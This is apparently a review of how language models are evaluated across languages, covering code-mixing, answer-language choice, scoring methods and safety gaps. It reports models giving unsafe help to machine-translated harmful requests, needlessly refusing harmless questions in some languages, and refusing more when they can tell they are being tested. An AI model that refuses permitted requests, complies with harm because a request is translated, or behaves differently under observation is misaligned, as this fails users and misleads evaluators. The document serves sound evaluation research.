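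PINGPONG has the most natural text but provides the weakest evidence about the effect of mixing languages. Gemma2-9B answered 9 percent of its Indonesian-English questions correctly and 92 percent of its Sundanese-Indonesian-English questions. The two sets used different conversations and questions, and many questions required local knowledge. Neither set has a single-language version, so the effect of mixing on these scores is unknown.

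The tests with both controls suggest that adding English words to another language is mostly harmless and often helps weaker models. Putting foreign words into English lowers scores, even for the largest models tested, but bilinguals also like this kind of mixing least. All these tasks have short answers that are right or wrong, so none of them tests whether a model gives worse advice to someone who mixes languages.

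### Which language the model answers in

A model can understand a mixed-language message and still reply in a language the user didn't want. *OLA* tests for this with Korean and English. In its simpler part, GPT-4o put nouns from one language into questions in the other. Native speakers said which language they would expect in the answer, and *OLA* kept the prompts on which at least two agreed. The speakers expected the answer to be in the language that supplied the question's grammar.

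When a Korean sentence contained English nouns, the models almost always answered in Korean. When an English sentence contained Korean nouns, Gemini 3 Pro answered in English only 22 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 only 24 percent. GPT-5.1 did even worse with Chinese nouns (9 percent) and Indonesian nouns (17 percent). All the models were nearly perfect when the prompt named the language to use, so they could answer in English but failed to infer which language the user wanted. Korean answers were more likely when the prompt had a larger share of Korean letters or ended with a Korean word.

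The English prompts may exaggerate the problem. One includes "doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동", where the first Korean phrase is "warm-up set" written in Korean letters. CodeMixQA's Korean feedback singled out this kind of insertion as unnatural. A real user who typed this would probably be more comfortable in Korean, so answering in Korean would be a sensible guess.

The harder part of *OLA* combines an instruction in one language with a passage in the other, which is closer to real use. People expected explanations in the language of the instruction, but wanted edited passages to stay in their original language. Models met these expectations 58 to 68 percent of the time. In over 90 percent of the templates, at least two raters said a mismatch would make them specify the language from then on or reject the answer.

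Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, tested language switches between turns. They machine-translated 182 English conversations from an existing test into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. They then changed the language of the last user message and recorded how often the answer was in the new language.

| Model | From English to another language | From another language to English |
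|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did the task about equally well whichever way the language changed, so it evidently understood the English messages it answered in Spanish or Arabic.

A preference for whichever language isn't English explains Claude's behavior in both columns better than "context-anchoring", Kim and colleagues' term for staying in the language of the conversation. A model that stayed in that language would have kept answering in English in the first column. The preference for non-English languages also matches *OLA*'s results, but it doesn't explain why Claude followed 81 percent of the time when conversations moved from Spanish to Arabic and only 19 percent of the time when they moved from Arabic to Spanish.

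The earlier turns, including the assistant's, were translations not written by the tested models, so live conversations might go differently. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the percentages are better evidence that products differ than of how any current chatbot behaves.

### When the answer language is an error

Suppose a student has been asking about sociology in Spanish and then writes, "Please explain how cultural values shape these problems." She may want to continue in English, perhaps because she has an essay to write. Or she may have copied the question from an assignment and still want the answer in Spanish. GPT-5 would serve her better in the first case and Claude Opus 4.5 in the second.

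Replying in the language of the latest message seems the better default when the whole message is in a new language, because the switch is the most recent evidence of what the user wants. It would still fail for the student who wrote "Speak Papiamentu!" in English. Kim and colleagues present the two policies as design choices and did not ask users which they prefer.

Ignoring an instruction is a clearer failure. When Kim and colleagues told the models to "always respond in the language of the user's most recent message", Claude's rate of English answers fell from 7.7 to 7.1 percent. The models in *OLA* obeyed almost perfectly when told to use a particular language, so naming the language may work better than stating a rule. But the two studies used different models and conversations, and nobody has compared the two kinds of instruction directly.

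A team that studies something other than answer language, such as the quality of advice, should still record the language of every answer. Otherwise it may attribute a difference to the user's mixing of languages when the difference arose because the model answered in another language. The team can also run the items a second time with the answer language specified.

### Checking a set of mixed items

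The best raters are bilinguals from the community under study who mix the languages in their own writing. They should see the generated items shuffled with real messages, without knowing which are which. If the real messages average 4.5 and the generated ones 3, the items need more work. If both average 3, the raters may simply dislike mixed-language writing. Each item needs several raters because people disagree about what sounds natural.

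It helps to ask readers about spelling and switch points separately, since CodeMixQA's single naturalness score hid the problem with Hindi script. For spelling, readers can say whether they would type the words this way on a phone. Spelling should vary, so that *nahi* and *nhi* both appear, but a program shouldn't invent variants that no one uses. For switch points, readers can mark any word they would have left in the other language. Words that several readers mark, such as *tohfa* in the English sentence about the wedding, should be changed back to that language.

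Every mixed item also needs a version in each language alone. The wedding sentence would need these:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Mixed | Kal meri sister ki shaadi hai aur mujhe gift khareedna hai. |
| Romanized Hindi | Kal meri behen ki shaadi hai aur mujhe tohfa khareedna hai. |
| Hindi script | कल मेरी बहन की शादी है और मुझे तोहफ़ा ख़रीदना है। |
| English | My sister's wedding is tomorrow and I have to buy a gift. |

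The romanized Hindi version matters most because it differs from the mixed one only in the two English words. The version in Hindi script also differs in alphabet, so a drop in performance could come from the English words or the alphabet.

A bilingual speaker can also write the mixed message first, as they would really send it, and then write the same request in each language. This takes longer than generation, but it keeps the mixed version natural, and any stiff phrasing ends up in the single-language controls. A second bilingual speaker should check that the request is the same in every version.

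## Scoring answers in languages the researchers do not read

A test in six languages can easily produce thousands of answers that nobody on the research team can read. The team has four main ways to score them.

| Method | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Native raters | Tens of cents per answer, plus weeks of hiring and training | Raters disagree, and some languages have few available |
| Model judge reading the original | One model request per answer | The judge misunderstands the language or refuses to label harmful text |
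| Model judge reading an English translation | A translation and a model request per answer | The translation hides nonsense or harm |
| Trained safety classifier | Very little, since small ones run on a laptop | It misses harm or raises false alarms in languages it saw little of in training |

### Four labels for an answer

Many safety tests record only whether an answer is harmful. That isn't enough to compare answers across languages when, for example, a user asks how to get a fake driver's license.

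| Label | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Refused | Says it can't help with forged documents |
| Safe help | Explains how to apply for a real license |
| Unsafe help | Explains how to get a forged one |
| Deflection | Lists the rules for overtaking on a highway |

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't help with it, so it looks safe if researchers count only unsafe answers. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label 250 answers to harmful requests in each of six African languages. The results for two of the languages show this problem.

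| | Unsafe help | Refused | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% |
| Amharic | 21.6% | 15.2% | 63.2% |

By unsafe help alone, the models look safer in Amharic. But they rarely refused in Amharic, and when they did engage with the request, 59 percent of their answers gave unsafe help, compared with 32 percent in Swahili. (The raters chose three different labels for 36 of the Amharic answers. Even if all 36 ended up under deflection, 122 clear cases would remain, against at most 23 in Swahili.)

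Deflection often seems to come from poor comprehension, because it also happens with harmless requests. DeepSeek-3.2 deflected 11 percent of harmless requests in English and 47 percent in Amharic. Better comprehension in a newer model may also lead to more unsafe help. On Amharic requests about African situations, Grok-3 deflected 50.2 percent and gave unsafe help with 13.1 percent, while Grok-4.3 deflected 27.4 percent and gave unsafe help with 18.4 percent. These figures come from a model judge that is not very reliable in Amharic.

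Akinode and colleagues had no label for safe help. They told the judge to count irrelevant, incomplete or evasive answers as deflections, which could have included useful answers that avoided the harmful part. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro had a deflection rate of 21.9 percent in English, which it has no trouble understanding. If safe help were counted as refusal instead, a model that refuses every question about licenses would score the same as one that explains how to get a real license.

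It also helps to score the quality of the language separately. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a safety test in ten African languages, found many answers that failed to help only because they were garbled or incomplete, which the paper terms "incidental non-assistance". Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 out of 100 for linguistic quality in English and 8.4 in the African languages. Gaikwad excluded copyright requests for a similar reason. The model Gaikwad tested reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent Yoruba, so its failure to produce Yoruba lyrics wasn't evidence of caution.

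### Native raters

Native raters are the best standard available, but they are expensive for a large test. Akinode and colleagues paid 20 cents per label, so three labels for each of their 1,500 answers cost about $900. At that rate, 10,000 answers would cost $6,000. Tasawong and colleagues paid their raters $18 an hour. They left out Laos and Cambodia, among other countries, because they couldn't find anyone there who met their requirements.

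Raters also find some answers hard to label. Akinode's three raters all disagreed on 14.4 percent of the Amharic answers, compared with 5.7 percent across the six languages. When an answer barely makes sense, raters may be unable to tell whether the model was refusing, helping or doing neither. A team should report such cases separately, because forcing them into one category could change that category's rate.

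### A model judge that reads the original

Akinode and colleagues compared three model judges with the majority label from native raters. The table gives the share of answers on which each judge matched that label, excluding answers with three different human labels.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
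| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

All three judges did worst in Amharic, the only one of these languages with its own script. The two newer judges did better than GPT-4.1 in every language except Swahili, though chance could explain differences of a few points. The raters didn't label any English answers, so the table can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the language and how much from the labels.

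Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. In Igbo, GPT-4.1's labels matched the raters' on 72 percent of GPT-5.2's answers but only 45 percent of GPT-4o's. According to the raters, GPT-5.2 refused 52 percent of the Igbo requests and GPT-4o refused 4 percent. Clear refusals are probably easier to label, so a judge can seem more reliable just because the tested model refuses often.

A model judge can agree with human raters almost as well as they agree with each other. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had GPT-4o label answers in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and bilingual raters checked 3,000 of them. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.64 between the judge and the raters and 0.67 between the raters themselves. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was a reasonable substitute for a human rater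 on this task. The judge could still have made different kinds of errors in different languages, because kappa doesn't distinguish missed harm from false alarms.

When Azime and colleagues tried several models as judges, some blocked the material they were supposed to label. A team that drops the unlabeled answers may exclude the most harmful ones, so it should report how many are missing in each language.

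### A model judge that reads a translation

Translating the answers into English lets the researchers read them and lets the judge work in what is usually its best language. But a fluent translation can turn a garbled answer into a sensible one, so that a deflection looks like help, and a literal translation can make dangerous slang look harmless.

Akinode and colleagues found that commercial language models often refused to translate harmful requests, which is one reason they used a smaller open model for Yoruba. Dedicated translation programs may not have this problem, but their quality varies by language.

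Akinode and colleagues tested only judges that read the answers in the original language, so their results can't show whether translating the answers first would raise the 57 to 63 percent agreement in Amharic. A team could find out by having native speakers label a few hundred original answers, then comparing those labels with a judge's labels for the originals and for their translations.

### Trained safety classifiers

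Many safety classifiers, the models that companies use to screen requests and answers, are much less accurate outside English. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on conversations about African situations. Each conversation came with a written safety policy, and the task was to determine whether the chatbot had broken it. The researchers then machine-translated the material into ten African languages.

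The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
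| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The situations are African in all three settings, including the last, which the paper calls "full localization". The drop therefore comes from the change of language, including any translation errors, not from local content. Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic score to discard poor translations, and checked the score with one volunteer in each of four languages. When everything was translated, the error rate was 24 percent in Swahili and 44 percent in Chichewa.

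Eleven of the 15 models did better when the policy stayed in English, so a team should probably give its judge English instructions even when the answers are in another language. PolyGuard's score hardly changed, but it was low to begin with. It also missed more violations in English than in the African languages, so an F1 score can stay steady while the type of error changes.

Some models' scores drop much less in Southeast Asian languages. Tasawong and colleagues had safeguard models label answers on general topics, again with 100 as a perfect score. GPT-4o scored 90.4 in English and averaged 88.2 in the seven other languages, while Qwen3Guard scored 91.3 and 89.8. On answers about local taboos, GPT-4o scored only 64.5 even in English, similar to its score on requests about those taboos.

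An average across languages can hide serious problems in one of them. LlamaGuard-4 wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of safe answers in English, 2.9 percent in Malay and 29.5 percent in Tamil, so a study that used it would make models look more dangerous in Tamil than they are. LlamaGuard-3 8B wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of safe answers in both English and Burmese, but its F1 scores imply that it caught about 73 percent of harmful answers in English and only 44 percent in Burmese. A study that used it would miss more than half of the harmful answers in Burmese and make models look too safe.

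Refusal detectors can work much better when they are trained in the languages of the answers they check. Azime and colleagues tested an existing multilingual detector that had no training in African languages, and its F1 score was below 70. A small model that they trained on their own data scored above 90 in both English and the African languages. However, Grok 3 wrote all the refusals in that data and Google Translate translated them, so the model may do worse on refusals with different wording.

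### How a judge can create a false gap

If a judge makes more errors in one language, the tested model can seem to behave differently in that language even if its behavior is the same. In an invented example, a model gives 10,000 answers to harmful requests in each of two languages, and 3 percent of the answers in each language are unsafe. The judge catches 90 percent of the unsafe answers in both languages but wrongly flags more safe answers in the second.

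| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 300 | 300 |
| Unsafe answers flagged (90%) | 270 | 270 |
| Safe answers | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 97 (1%) | 582 (6%) |
| All flagged answers | 367 | 852 |
| Measured unsafe response rate | 3.7% | 8.5% |

The model seems more than twice as likely to give unsafe help in the other language. Running more items wouldn't remove this gap, because the judge would keep making the same errors.

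A team can correct the measured rate in the same way as a count of mixed-language messages, using error rates from a sample that people have labeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the method for model judges. The corrected rate is the measured rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. For English, this gives (3.67 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 0.03, or 3 percent. For the other language, (8.52 − 6) / (90 − 6) is also 3 percent.

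The team needs separate error rates for each language. If it used the English error rates for both, the corrected rates would be 3 percent in English and 8.4 percent in the other language, so the false gap would grow from 4.9 to 5.4 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that using one labeled sample to compare several models requires justification, and the same reasoning applies to languages.

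Error rates from another study may not apply either. Gaikwad used the classifier Llama-Guard-3-1B, which flagged answers as unsafe in other languages but flagged none of the 75 English answers. Tasawong and colleagues found that the same classifier wrongly flagged 14.3 percent of safe English answers. At that rate, it should have flagged about 11 of Gaikwad's English answers even if all were safe. The two sets of answers were evidently too different to share an error rate, so native speakers would have to check Gaikwad's answers to show how much of the gap between English and the other languages is real.

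### Using a sample rated by native speakers

A small random sample measures the catch rate poorly when unsafe answers are rare. In the invented example, 600 random answers would contain only about 18 unsafe ones. It is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged answers separately and estimate the unsafe response rate directly.

Suppose native speakers of the other language read 200 flagged answers and find that 63 are really unsafe. They also read 400 unflagged answers and find one that the judge missed. The judge flagged 8.52 percent of all answers and left 91.48 percent unflagged, so the estimated rate is:

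8.52% × 63/200 + 91.48% × 1/400 = 2.9%

In English, the raters might find 147 unsafe answers among 200 flagged ones and one among 400 unflagged ones. That also gives an estimated unsafe rate of 2.9 percent, so the gap between the languages disappears. With three raters per answer at 20 cents per rating, the check would cost $360 per language.

The estimate is still uncertain, mainly because the judge misses so few answers that the number in the sample depends heavily on chance. The estimate would be 2.7 percent if the raters had found no missed answers in the other language, and 3.4 percent if they had found three. The team should therefore report a confidence interval that accounts for the size of the rated sample.

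Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors works poorly when the judge is weak. If a judge caught 60 percent of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 30 percent of safe ones, an error of 1 point in the measured rate would change the corrected rate by more than 3 points. With a judge this weak, or a test of only a few hundred answers, it is better to have native speakers label every answer.

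## Reading differences in safety behavior between languages

In 2023, GPT-4 refused harmful requests less often when researchers machine-translated them into low-resource languages than in English, according to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. Later studies repeated the test on other models, and many report that models are less safe outside English. Whether such a gap matters to people who speak the language depends on whose behavior the test imitates.

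### Outsiders and native speakers

Most of these tests imitate an outsider who writes a request in English and puts it through a translation program. The outsider doesn't need to know the other language and has no reason to prefer one over another. Someone with bad intentions anywhere could therefore exploit a weakness in any language, so companies have good reason to run such tests.

A woman in Patna who asks in romanized Hindi about a medicine from the local market uses her own spelling and some English words, and the medicine may not exist elsewhere. Her message has little in common with a formal Hindi translation of an American request. A model that does badly on the translation could still answer her well, and one that passes could tell her that a dangerous product is safe, as a model did in the Hausa example that Lemofouet and colleagues cite.

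Native speakers can also suffer from needless refusals. Most people rarely ask for anything harmful, so they are probably more likely to have a harmless question refused than to receive dangerous help. The rates below are invented.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 3% |
| Language B | 95% | 25% |
| Language C | 70% | 3% |

Testing only harmful requests would show no difference between English and language B, even though the model refuses a quarter of ordinary questions written in language B.

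### Separating the causes of a gap

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate several possible causes of the safety gap between languages. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English with translations into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They sent the requests to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly smaller and cheaper ones. Running most of the models at four levels of randomness gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, giving 1.9 million answers, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each was safe.

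The analysis uses item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. 0 becomes 50 percent, and larger numbers come closer to 100 percent.

| Symbol | Quantity | Meaning |
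|---|---|---|
| θ | General robustness | How reliably the model gives safe answers |
| β | Prompt difficulty | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | Language difficulty | How much harder requests in general are in this language |
| τ | Prompt-specific gap | How much harder this request is in this language than β and γ predict |

The other two parameters adjust for a model being unusually strong or weak in one language (δ) and for some requests separating safe models from unsafe ones more sharply than others (α). In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

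In the invented example below, α is 1 and δ is 0.

| | θ | β | γ | τ | θ − (β + γ + τ) | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any request in English | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Ordinary request in language B | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Request with a specific gap in language B | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 50% |

The prompt-specific gap measures differential item functioning, so item 20 in the earlier example of 20 harmful requests would have a large τ.

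The answers alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to the difficulty of a language and subtracting 1 from the gap of every request in it would give the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that most gaps are close to zero, and used the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages as fixed points. In tests on simulated data, this worked well when some requests were harder in the other language and others were easier. But when half were harder and none were easier, 60 percent of the chosen fixed points had a gap, which is worse than choosing at random. A translation problem that affected most of a test could therefore still be mistaken for a difficult language.

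### When English is the least safe language

In 22 of the 61 configurations, models gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. GPT models more often had their highest rate of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

The 22 configurations are not independent, because some are the same model at different levels of randomness, which changes its behavior little. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models. The gap was far larger in some models than in others. The table gives unsafe response rates for Grok, including reasoning versions, which work through a problem before answering.

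| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Grok without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Grok with reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| All Grok configurations | 22.0% | 12.3% |

English also had the highest unsafe response rate in the combined results, largely because Grok accounted for more than a quarter of the configurations. Most configurations did worse in some other language, which the combined average does not show.

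Grok might look safer in Bengali because it understands Bengali less well. Zhang and colleagues had a model check Grok's answers in English, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese for signs of incomprehension. It found these signs most often in Javanese, in about 4 percent of answers. Removing those answers raised the unsafe response rate in Javanese from 15.4 to 16.1 percent, still well below the English rate of 22.3 percent. But the check counted any answer that engaged with the content as understood, so it could have missed partial misunderstandings.

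Partial misunderstanding does seem to matter in other tests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that two small open models refused long adversarial requests more often in Bengali than in English, by 28 and 41 points. When the models didn't refuse, their answers were less harmful outside English, with average harm scores of 51 and 55 out of 100, compared with 73 for both models in English. The paper attributes this to weaker ability to follow the requests, not greater caution. On direct requests, harm scores mostly rose outside English, so a model's trouble with complicated requests would not protect a native speaker who asks a plain question.

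Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second test, XSafety, and again found 22 configurations that did worst in English, out of 53. They take this as evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one test. However, the second group of 22 had eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT ones, so whether a particular model does worst in English seems to depend partly on the requests. The requests in both tests were also originally written in English, so neither test measures how models respond to requests written by native speakers of the other languages.

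Language alone was a poor predictor of whether an answer was safe. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions scored 0.53 using only the language, 0.70 using only the model, and 0.94 using the full formula. Language predicted so little partly because the safety gaps between languages run in opposite directions in different models and largely cancel out. A claim that chatbots in general are less safe in Thai, for example, needs results for each model.

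### Mistranslations behind the largest gaps

Some of the largest prompt-specific gaps came from bad translations. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into their languages. They found six severe mistranslations among the 50 with the most extreme gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. One Bengali translation turned a phrase for starting a car without its key into "warm a car", and a Chinese one changed drugging someone's drink to secretly drinking it.

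In cases like these, the measured gap may not reflect any difference in safety. The judge marked only 43 percent of the answers to the Bengali car request as safe, but some of the rest may have been harmless advice about a cold engine.

Mistranslation may not fully explain even that example. The same request produced seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study, each in a different language. Its gap in Thai was nearly as large as in Bengali (7.9 and 8.2), but the Thai version was not one of the six severe mistranslations. The English version could be unusual, for instance if models have learned to refuse that phrase. Because the formula measures gaps relative to English, a request that is unusually easy to refuse in English appears to have a gap in every other language.

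Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in prompt-specific gaps overall. Thirty of the 50 extreme cases had perfect translations, and native speakers thought 12 of those 30 involved something that didn't carry over, such as a reference to the FBI or wording that sounded less threatening in their language. Correcting every translation would probably remove some of the strangest results but leave most of the smaller gaps.

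The English requests also had problems. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 how harmful each one looked, it rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about protecting a credit card from criminals. The study counts refusing to answer that question as safe, although a user would reasonably see the refusal as a failure.

The formula also treats safety as a single quality. This fits these data, because models that refused one kind of harmful request usually refused the others. However, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a broader analysis of 192 models on eight safety tests, found three factors: strictness of refusal, truthfulness and context-dependent harm. A high robustness score in Zhang's study is therefore good evidence that a model refuses harmful requests, but weak evidence that it gives correct advice about a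 local medicine.

### Zero unsafe answers in English

Gaikwad's much smaller experiment shows how uncertain a simple comparison can be. The table shows how many answers from Llama 3.1 8B the judge labeled unsafe for English and each of five machine translations. The contextual requests come with a background text.

| Language | Standard requests (50) | Contextual requests (25) | All (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
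| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Together, the five translations drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3 percent, while English drew 0 out of 75. The true English rate may still be above zero. A model that gave unsafe answers to 4 percent of such requests would have about a 5 percent chance of giving none in 75 (0.96^75). If the true English rate were near 4 percent, the gap would be about 5 points instead of 9.

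The 375 answers are also weaker evidence than answers to 375 separate requests would be, because they respond to the same 75 requests in five languages. If a request that gets an unsafe answer in Hindi tends to get one in Bengali too, the Bengali answer adds little new information. Based on the counts in the table, the 35 unsafe answers could come from anywhere from 10 to 35 different requests.

Gaikwad's significance test treats all 375 answers as independent and gives a probability of 0.0013 that a difference this large would arise by chance. If the same seven requests had failed in all five languages, the fairest comparison would be 7 of 75 against 0 of 75, for which the same test gives about 0.007. Even in that extreme case, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

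Even if the differences between languages aren't due to chance, errors by the translation program or the judge could have caused them. Two thirds of the unsafe answers came from the contextual requests, which made up a third of the test. These requests are longer, so a translation program has more opportunities to make a mistake. Gaikwad calls the rates outside English a lower bound, but the judge could just as easily have made them too high by marking safe answers as unsafe.

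Gaikwad also notes that 9.3 percent is far below the 79 percent that the 2023 experiment found in low-resource languages, and suggests that safety training has improved. It may well have, but these figures can't show by how much, because the experiments used different models and different requests. The 2023 experiment tested GPT-4, while the newer one tested a small open model with requests from a test published in 2024.

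### Harmless requests in South Asian and African languages

The prompts in IndicSafe, a test by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, are closer to what native speakers might ask, since they concern South Asian subjects and native speakers translated them. A quarter of the 500 prompts are harmless questions. All 60,000 answers in the results are to prompts in the 12 South Asian languages, so readers can compare Hindi with Odia, for example, but can't compare either language with English.

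The unsafe response rates of the ten models ranged from 1 percent for Grok-3 to 49.5 percent for Qwen1.5-7B. The judge's instructions define a factually incorrect answer as unsafe, so these rates don't measure only harmful help. Only 4.6 percent of Qwen's answers were labeled "safe". Even if all of those were answers to harmless questions, at least 82 percent of its answers to harmless questions got some other label. Many of Qwen's "unsafe" answers were therefore probably mistakes or garbled text, which are a problem for users but a different one from harmful help.

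The limit on answer length may also have affected the labels. Each answer could have at most 200 tokens, and the same content usually takes more tokens in South Asian scripts than in English. The judge labeled some unfinished answers "ambiguous", a label it used especially often in Odia. Cutting answers off can also lower harm scores, because a shorter answer usually contains less usable detail.

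Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also give each model a consistency score, ranging from 58 percent for Mistral 7B to 85 percent for Grok-3. The score appears to measure how often a translation gets the prompt's most common label. For a person who uses one language, it is more relevant than the 12.8 percent agreement across all 12 languages.

Mistral 7B refused 61.6 percent of the harmless questions in Punjabi, 30.4 percent in Bengali and 24 percent in Odia. Each rate is based on 125 questions, so a difference of 30 points is too large to be due to chance. Qwen refused most often in Hindi (33.6 percent), which has more digital text than any of the other 11 languages, so needless refusal doesn't always rise as a language's resources shrink. A response counted as a refusal could also be a model saying that it doesn't know Punjabi, which calls for a different remedy than excessive caution.

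The models Akinode and colleagues tested often refused close to half of the harmless requests overall, perhaps because they were worded like harmful ones. English and the African languages differed most clearly in deflection, not refusal.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compares how models respond to harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. On average, models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in languages with plenty of digital text, 78.9 percent in a middle group and 43.9 percent in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8 percent of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they still distinguished between the two kinds. Patterns inside the models also separated harmful from harmless requests well in most of the languages. This suggests that the models often recognized a harmful request and answered anyway.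 The remaining 56.1 percent of responses to harmful requests in low-resource languages may include deflections, so that figure is not the rate of unsafe responses.

### Figures from companies and government institutes

AI companies publish safety results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, covers harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. For each test, it reports one figure for all seven languages combined.

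| | Through the API, without a system prompt | On Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with an answer that did not facilitate harm | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

A failure rate combined across seven languages limits how high the rate in any one of them can be. If each language had the same number of requests and every failure on Claude.ai happened in one language, that language would have a failure rate of 3.3 percent on harmful requests (7 × 0.47) and 2.4 percent on harmless ones (7 × 0.34), which is reassuringly low. For the API, the same calculation gives a limit of 37 percent on harmful requests, so a large gap between languages is possible. These limits don't apply to languages outside the seven, such as Swahili or Bengali.

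*Section 8*, an online summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, mentions "minimal differences" between the same seven languages but gives no rate for any of them. A table of the seven rates would let readers check this.

Government institutes could provide independent figures. A ten-member network for AI measurement, which includes Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union, completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this work and the need to test AI across borders and languages, but does not report safety results by language. The UK institute compared languages in *RealityTest*, but did not cover harmful requests.

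### How the method of testing can change the gap

Researchers can get different safety gaps between languages from the same answers, depending on how they calculate them. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and counted failures only among requests that a model had answered safely in English. On this measure, average failure rates ranged from 21.9 percent for the best model to 44.4 percent for the worst. Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone applied the same condition to the same answers in other ways.

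Excluding requests that failed in English removes failures unrelated to translation, but it makes the comparison one-sided. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 requests in English and to a different 10 in language B. The overall rates are equal, but 10 of the 90 requests it answered safely in English count as failures in language B. Because models' answers vary between runs, even a second run in English would produce some such failures. The measure also can't show when a model does worse in English, as Grok did.

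The form of a request may also matter. In *IndoSafety* (2025), a test in Indonesian languages, the model Sailor2 gave unsafe answers to 27–33% of requests phrased as questions and 6–8% of those phrased as commands. The questions and commands asked for different things, so phrasing may not be the cause. If it is, a translator who turns commands into polite questions could create a difference in unsafe answer rates between languages.

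The language a model answers in can itself affect safety. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) kept the request in English and varied only the language models had to answer in after reading a translated web page. Across four models, 50.3 percent of answers were harmful when models answered in English, and 57.4 percent when they answered in the language of the page. This is another reason to record the language of every answer.

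Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), telling four models that they were being tested raised their refusal of harmful requests by 14.4 points in Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. If a model normally refuses less in Hindi than in English, a test it recognizes could therefore make the gap look smaller than it is for real users.

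### Questions to ask about a reported gap

Suppose a study reports that a model is twice as likely to give harmful help in Bengali as in English. The table lists questions to ask about this claim, with invented answers that would weaken it or change its meaning.

| Question | Answer that should give a reader pause |
|---|---|
| How many different requests were there, and how many runs of each? | There were 75 requests with one run each, and the count was 8 failures against 4. |
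| Did a Bengali speaker read the requests behind the gap? | Two mistranslated requests account for most of the extra failures. |
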